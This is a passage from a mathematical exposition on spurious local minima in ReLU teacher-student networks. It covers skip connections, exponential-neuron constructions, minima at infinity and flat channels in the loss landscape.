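Two width thresholds follow from this. A network with $N$ neurons is wide enough to reach the convex optimum. If a solution used more than $N$ neurons, their outputs on the data would be linearly dependent, so one could rescale the neurons without changing the fit or the penalty until one vanished.

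With $N+1$ neurons, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the objective never increases. The same rescaling first frees a neuron, in whichever direction does not increase the penalty. If the network is not yet optimal, either resizing an existing neuron or growing the free one lowers the objective. The objective therefore cannot be higher everywhere around a spurious minimum, but flat spurious minima may remain, each with a path out along which the objective stays constant.

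These widths are far above the one or two extra neurons used in the teacher-student experiments. A 17-neuron teacher in 17 dimensions has 289 weights, so identifying them takes roughly 289 examples or more, which puts the second threshold at about 290 neurons. The optimum also differs from the teacher, because weight decay shrinks the weights, which introduces some error.

### Infinitely wide students

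Theories of very wide networks give two kinds of convergence guarantee. In the *neural tangent kernel* regime, the network is so wide and its initial weights are so large that each neuron barely moves. Training is then almost a linear problem and reaches zero loss on a finite data set. But neurons that barely move do not reach the teacher's directions, and Safran and colleagues cite a proof that such methods cannot learn even a single ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in $d$. *Mean-field* theory follows the distribution of the neurons as their number goes to infinity. The neurons can move far, and since the loss is a convex function of the distribution, training reaches the global minimum under suitable conditions, such as starting with neurons in all directions. The minimum of Zimmermann and colleagues that persists at every width doesn't contradict this, because all its neurons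 lie in three directions and a neuron at 240° would lower the loss. But the mean-field guarantees usually need infinitely or exponentially many neurons, and they don't determine how wide a student must be for a given teacher.

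## Adding a linear skip connection or a special neuron

Instead of more ReLU neurons, one can give the student a component of a different kind. Zimmermann and colleagues add a *linear skip*, a trained vector $c$ that connects the input directly to the output:

$$\hat y(x)=c\cdot x+\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i\cdot x).$$

A linear skip connection adds only $d$ weights. Residual networks also have skip connections, but theirs usually bypass a few layers at a time.

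### The skip absorbs the linear half

The linear halves of the ReLUs add up to $\tfrac12\sum_ia_ib_i\cdot x$, which joins the skip. What remains is the *centred network* $\tfrac12\sum_ia_i|b_i\cdot x|$. If the teacher has a skip $c^*$, which may be zero, the split of the loss into an even and a linear error becomes

$$L=L_C+\tfrac12\Big\|c-c^*+\tfrac12\Big(\sum_ia_ib_i-\sum_ia_i^*b_i^*\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

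$$L_C=\tfrac18\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_ia_i|b_i\cdot x|-\sum_ia_i^*|b_i^*\cdot x|\Big)^2\Big].$$

Without skips, the second term of $L$ is the order-1 term of the Hermite expansion.

A trained skip can make this term zero for any neuron weights. The term must be zero at a local minimum, because otherwise moving $c$ towards the value that cancels it would lower the loss. The skip network therefore has the same local minima as the centred loss $L_C$, with the matching $c$ added, and the same loss at each. Training with a skip amounts to training the centred network, in which $b_i$ and $-b_i$ are equally good.

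### The theorem and its conditions

Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a local minimum of the skip network's population loss has zero loss under four conditions:

- The teacher's output weights are positive.
- The teacher's weight vectors lie in one plane through the origin, although the input can have any number of dimensions.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
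- The student's output weights at the minimum are positive or zero.

The teacher whose spurious minima persist at every student width meets the first two conditions. In its two-dimensional setting, adding two weights therefore removes minima that remain however many neurons are added, as long as the student's output weights are non-negative. The theorem does not show whether spurious minima exist with negative output weights.

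Zero loss also gives most of the teacher's weights. Suppose that the student has matched width and no two teacher vectors lie on the same line. Functions $|b\cdot x|$ for different lines are linearly independent, so each student neuron must match one teacher neuron up to sign. The skip then contains information about the signs:

$$c-c^*=\sum_{i\ \text{reversed}}a_i^*b_i^*.$$

If the teacher has no skip connection, $c$ determines which neurons are reversed, unless two different sets of teacher neurons have the same sum, as with the three vectors at 120°.

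### Why a positive-loss minimum cannot exist

The proof works with the centred loss. Take all weight vectors to have length one, let $R$ be the centred student's output minus the centred teacher's, and define

$$F(u)=\pi\,\mathbb E\big[R(x)\,|u\cdot x|\big]$$

for every unit vector $u$. This measures how strongly the error correlates with a neuron in direction $u$. The derivative of $L_C$ with respect to $a_i$ is $F(b_i)/2\pi$, and turning $b_i$ changes $L_C$ in proportion to $a_i$ times the slope of $F$. At a critical point, $F$ and its slope are therefore zero at every student neuron with a nonzero output weight. Multiplying out the squared error then gives

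$$L_C=-\frac1{4\pi}\sum_ka_k^*F(b_k^*).$$

*Student neurons stay in the teacher's span.* Suppose some student vectors at a local minimum have components outside the span of the teacher's vectors, and all these components are stretched by the same factor. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the sum of the curvatures along this stretch and along certain motions within the span is a multiple of the slope along the stretch. At a local minimum the slope is zero and no curvature is negative, so all these curvatures are zero.

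At a minimum, a direction with zero curvature also has zero mixed curvature with every other direction, including the one that lengthens all student vectors together. The mixed curvature with that direction is half the rate at which stretching the outside components increases the student's mean squared output. If the outside components were not zero, this rate would be positive, because each neuron's output is convex and never negative. The outside components must therefore be zero.

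This step also holds for the ordinary ReLU loss when the student's output weights are nonnegative. The squared loss therefore doesn't need the small length penalty in $G$ that removes such components.

*An idle neuron forces a perfect fit.* Zimmermann and colleagues' result on idle neurons also holds for the centred loss, where it extends to two-dimensional inputs because the teacher's output weights are positive. For this loss, $F$ is the function that must be zero everywhere, so the formula above gives zero loss.

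The formula also covers a student whose output weights are fixed at 1, where a neuron can become idle only by shrinking to length zero. At a local minimum, growing it again in any direction $u$ must not lower the loss, so $F(u)\ge0$ for every $u$. By the formula, the loss is then at most zero. Fixing the output weights at 1 is therefore a simple way to satisfy the theorem's last condition.

*Student and teacher lines alternate.* All the neurons now lie in one plane. The centred network does not distinguish $b$ from $-b$, so each neuron is a line through the origin, which we describe by an angle between 0° and 180°. Assume that student and teacher lines do not coincide (the full proof also covers the case where they do), and write $F$ as a function of the angle. Between the lines it satisfies

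$$F''''+2F''+F=0,$$

and at each line its third derivative jumps by 4 times the neuron's output weight, upwards for student neurons and downwards for teacher neurons. A thin elastic ring bent by point forces obeys the same equation. In this picture the student and teacher neurons push in opposite directions, and the ring has zero displacement and zero slope at every student line.

If the gap between two neighbouring student lines contains no teacher line, nothing bends the ring there, so $F$ is zero throughout the gap and $F''$ is zero at both ends. If the gap contains a teacher line, $F$ is negative inside it and $F''$ is negative at both ends. Because $F''$ is continuous and neighbouring gaps share an end, all gaps must be of the same type. They can't all be empty, since $F$ would then be a sum of positive contributions from the student alone and could not be zero at the student's lines.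 Every gap therefore contains at least one teacher line.

Two student neurons cannot share a line either. If they did, the loss would have curvature of the same sign as $F''$, which is negative, as they turned apart, each by an angle proportional to the other's output weight. The $n$ student neurons therefore leave $n$ gaps, which need at least $n$ teacher neurons to fill them. This is impossible for $n>m$, so an over-parameterised student has no spurious minimum of the kind in the theorem. When $n=m$, each gap contains exactly one teacher line.

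*The alternating arrangement is a saddle.* The simplest example has two perpendicular teacher neurons with output weights 1. The loss has a critical point where the student's lines lie at 45° and 135° to the first teacher line and its output weights are about 0.982. The loss there is 0.0145. Turning both student lines in the same direction by a small angle $t$, in radians, lowers the loss by about $0.047\,t^2$. After a 45° turn, the student's lines coincide with the teacher's.

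For any number of neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a similar motion, in which all the student's lines turn the same way while their output weights adjust. They prove that its curvature is negative using a long trigonometric inequality, which an AI-assisted search found. They could not turn the inequality's proof into readable prose, so they state the inequality in the paper and give the proof only in Lean code.

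AI tools also contributed to much of the rest, including conjectures, counterexamples and proofs. An AI agent searching the literature found the connection with elastic rings. All the paper's results have complete Lean proofs.

### Finite data and teachers outside the plane

A version of the theorem holds for finite data sets with exact teacher labels, again with nonnegative student output weights. For a radius $r$ fixed in advance, if the inputs resemble a Gaussian sample closely enough, every local minimum that is the lowest point within distance $r$ has zero empirical loss. The distance accounts for the output weights, the directions and the skip mismatch.

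Fixing the radius excludes minima with very small neighbourhoods. As the data set grows, such minima could approach a saddle of the population loss while their neighbourhoods shrink, so the population theorem doesn't rule them out. The proof assumes that the result fails for a sequence of better and better data sets and derives a contradiction, so it gives no formula for how many examples are enough.

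The inputs can follow any distribution that is the same in every direction and has finite variance, not only a Gaussian. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output of both networks by the same number, so the population loss for such a distribution is a constant multiple of the Gaussian one. The finite-data theorem also covers these inputs.

Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the teacher's vectors do not have to lie in a plane. Their results on the teacher's span and on idle neurons already hold in every dimension. The obstacle is the alternation argument, which relies on the natural order of lines around the circle in a plane, an order that lines in three dimensions lack. If the conjecture is true, a skip connection also removes Safran and Shamir's minima, at least for non-negative output weights.

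Zimmermann and colleagues caution that their results do not imply that any particular algorithm converges. The theorem does not establish whether every saddle is strict, so the general results on escaping saddles do not apply directly. If training also adjusts the output weights, some of them could become negative.

### An exponential neuron

An earlier construction needs no assumption about the teacher or the inputs. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, consider binary classification with $N$ examples and labels $y_i=\pm1$, where the sign of the output $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The network can have any depth, width and activation function. They add one neuron with an exponential activation to its output and penalise that neuron's output weight:

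$$\tilde L=\sum_{i=1}^N\ell\Big(-y_i\big[f(x_i)+a\,e^{w\cdot x_i+b}\big]\Big)+\frac\lambda2a^2.$$

Here $w$ is a vector, $a$ and $b$ are numbers, and $\lambda$ is positive. Let $\ell_i'$ be the derivative of $\ell$ at the $i$-th example, and let

$$S=\sum_i\ell_i'\,y_i\,e^{w\cdot x_i+b}.$$

The exponential function is its own derivative, so the derivatives of $\tilde L$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ both contain $S$. At a critical point they give

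$$-S+\lambda a=0,\qquad -aS=0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and using the second gives $\lambda a^2=0$. Therefore, the added neuron's output weight and $S$ are both zero at every critical point.

Because $a=0$, changing $w$ slightly has no effect on the loss. If we start from a local minimum, each nearby choice of $w$ gives another local minimum, so $S$ must be zero there too. Expanding $S$ in powers of the change in $w$ shows that

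$$\sum_i\ell_i'\,y_i\,e^{w\cdot x_i+b}\,P(x_i)=0\qquad\text{for every polynomial }P.$$

If no input occurs with both labels, some polynomial satisfies $y_iP(x_i)\ge1$ at every example. Since $\ell$ never decreases, each term of the sum is then nonnegative, so every $\ell_i'$ must be zero. Liang and colleagues assume that $\ell'$ is zero only at negative arguments where $\ell$ has its minimum, as with $\ell(z)=\max\{z+1,0\}^3$. The original network therefore classifies every example correctly.

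The theorem also assumes that $\ell$ is twice differentiable and that some choice of weights lets the original network classify every example correctly. If $\ell$ is convex, the second assumption is unnecessary, and every local minimum has the lowest error rate the network can reach. Without the penalty, the loss still has bad local minima on some data sets.

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the construction as a way to force every local minimum to have an inactive neuron. The proof for the linear skip connection also uses an inactive neuron, to test whether the error has any pattern left to fit.

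Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, extended the result to regression and to classification with more than two classes, using one exponential neuron per output. Their theorem holds for any differentiable convex loss, including the squared loss, even if the network cannot fit the data. It therefore covers the matched-width ReLU student on any finite data set.

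Even so, saddles can be hard to detect in the enlarged problem. Liang and colleagues guarantee that they can be detected from derivatives up to order $2p$, where $p$ is the degree of a polynomial that separates the classes. Standard algorithms for escaping saddles use only second derivatives, so the guarantee covers them only when a linear function separates the classes.

### Minima at infinity

A loss without spurious minima can still trap an algorithm if it keeps decreasing along a path on which some weight grows forever. Suppose that the only example is $x=1$, $y=1$, and that the student $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x)$ starts at $\theta=-1$, where it is inactive. With the exponential neuron and a penalty of $\lambda a^2$, the squared loss is

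$$\big(a\,e^{w+b}-1\big)^2+\lambda a^2.$$

Setting $a=e^{-(w+b)}$ makes the first term zero and leaves $\lambda e^{-2(w+b)}$, which keeps falling as $w+b$ grows, so the loss never reaches a minimum along this path. The exponential neuron fits the example while $\theta$ stays at $-1$, so the original network learns nothing.

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, showed that the trick doesn't even need a neuron. Take any differentiable loss $L(\theta)$ whose global minimum is zero, and define

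$$\tilde L(\theta,a,b)=L(\theta)\Big(1+\big(a\,e^b-1\big)^2\Big)+\lambda a^2.$$

The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ again force $a=0$ at a critical point. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then $-2L(\theta)e^b$, which is zero only if $L(\theta)=0$. Every critical point is therefore a global minimum, so there are no saddles.

But suppose $\theta$ is at a spurious minimum of $L$ with loss $L_0$. Along the curve $a=e^{-b}$, the new loss is $L_0+\lambda e^{-2b}$, which decreases towards $L_0$ as $b$ grows, so the bad minimum has only moved to infinity. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $b$ eventually grows like $\tfrac12\ln(4\lambda t)$ after training time $t$. With $\lambda=1$, $b$ is only about 7.6 after a time of one million, so the run looks as if it had converged at the old minimum, and an algorithm that stops once the gradient is small will stop there.

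If $L$ is a loss whose global minima give the teacher's weights, this modified loss also meets the three demands of landscape design. A useful objective must therefore also prevent descent to infinity, which $G$ does through its length penalty.

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave readers to decide whether removing minima in this way is trivial or deep. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling had already described cases in which $b$ diverges and warned that their theorem does not guarantee efficient training.

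### A penalty on every weight

Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, responded by asking for a loss that has no bad local minima and also grows without limit as the weights grow. They point out that decreasing paths to infinity exist even without a special neuron. For the loss $(xyz-1)^2$, the points

$$(x,y,z)=\big(-1/k,\ \sqrt k,\ 1/k\big)$$

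move off to infinity as $k$ grows, while the loss falls towards 1 instead of 0. This example is less worrying than the previous one, because gradient descent with very small steps cannot follow the path. It keeps $x^2-y^2$ and $y^2-z^2$ constant, so one weight could grow forever only if all three did, and the loss would then increase.

Their solution penalises every weight. It uses a network with one hidden layer, biases $\beta_j$ and the squared ReLU as activation, and adds

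$$\frac13\sum_j\lambda_j\Big[|a_j|^3+2\big(\|b_j\|^2+\beta_j^2\big)^{3/2}\Big]$$

to a classification loss such as the logistic loss. If the student has at least $N+1$ neurons for $N$ distinct inputs, and the coefficients $\lambda_j$ are small, then for almost every choice of these coefficients every local minimum classifies all the examples correctly.

The proof again shows that at least one neuron is idle. At a critical point, each active neuron's coefficient $\lambda_j$ must be an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the examples. There are finitely many choices of signs and active examples, and once these are fixed, the matrices depend only on the derivatives of the loss at the $N$ examples. For almost every choice of coefficients, $N+1$ of them cannot all satisfy this condition with only $N$ numbers to vary, so at least one neuron must be zero. If making that neuron nonzero in any direction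 cannot lower the objective, the derivatives of the loss must all be small, which means that every example is on the correct side.

The width requirement is close to the best possible. Liang, Sun and Srikant construct data sets for which the logistic loss of a network with $n<N$ neurons has a local minimum that misclassifies at least a fraction $1-n/N$ of the examples. If the neurons are quadratic and a quadratic function can separate the classes, $2d+4$ neurons are enough for any number of examples.

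The guarantee is weaker than recovery because it concerns classification error on the training data, and the local minima need not be global minima of the penalised loss. It also requires more neurons than examples, so it does not cover the population loss.

### Flat channels in ordinary training

Paths to infinity also occur in unmodified networks. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained ordinary networks on regression tasks from standard random starts. A substantial share of runs entered a channel in which the weight vectors of two neurons approached each other while their output weights grew towards plus and minus infinity. This happened more often for rougher target functions.

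Write the two weight vectors as $w\pm\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length one, and their output weights as $\tfrac c2\pm\tfrac{a}{2\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is now a number. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the difference between the two neurons becomes a derivative, and the pair computes

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

The second term is a *gated linear unit*, a linear function multiplied by a gate that depends on the input. No pair of neurons with finite weights computes it exactly.

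Near the end of the channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the output weights grow like $1/\varepsilon$. The slope of the loss along the channel therefore shrinks like $\varepsilon^3$, so a hundredfold increase in the output weights makes the slope a million times smaller. The curvature across the channel grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so it stalls at an $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt\eta$. The point where it stalls looks like an ordinary flat minimum unless it is inspected closely.

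These channels are not necessarily bad, since Martinelli and colleagues found losses there similar to those at finite minima. In one example with two neurons, the best solution lies at infinity, and even a small penalty on the weights would keep training from finding it. Penalising every weight, as Liang, Sun and Srikant do, can therefore remove good solutions as well as bad ones.

The channels require two output weights of opposite signs, so a student whose output weights are all non-negative has none. If such a student's weight vectors have length one, the mean square of the centred network's output is at least $\tfrac14\sum_ia_i^2$, because the neurons' outputs cannot cancel. The loss therefore grows without limit if any output weight or the skip's mismatch does. With non-negative output weights, a linear skip removes the spurious minima of planar teachers without moving them to infinity.
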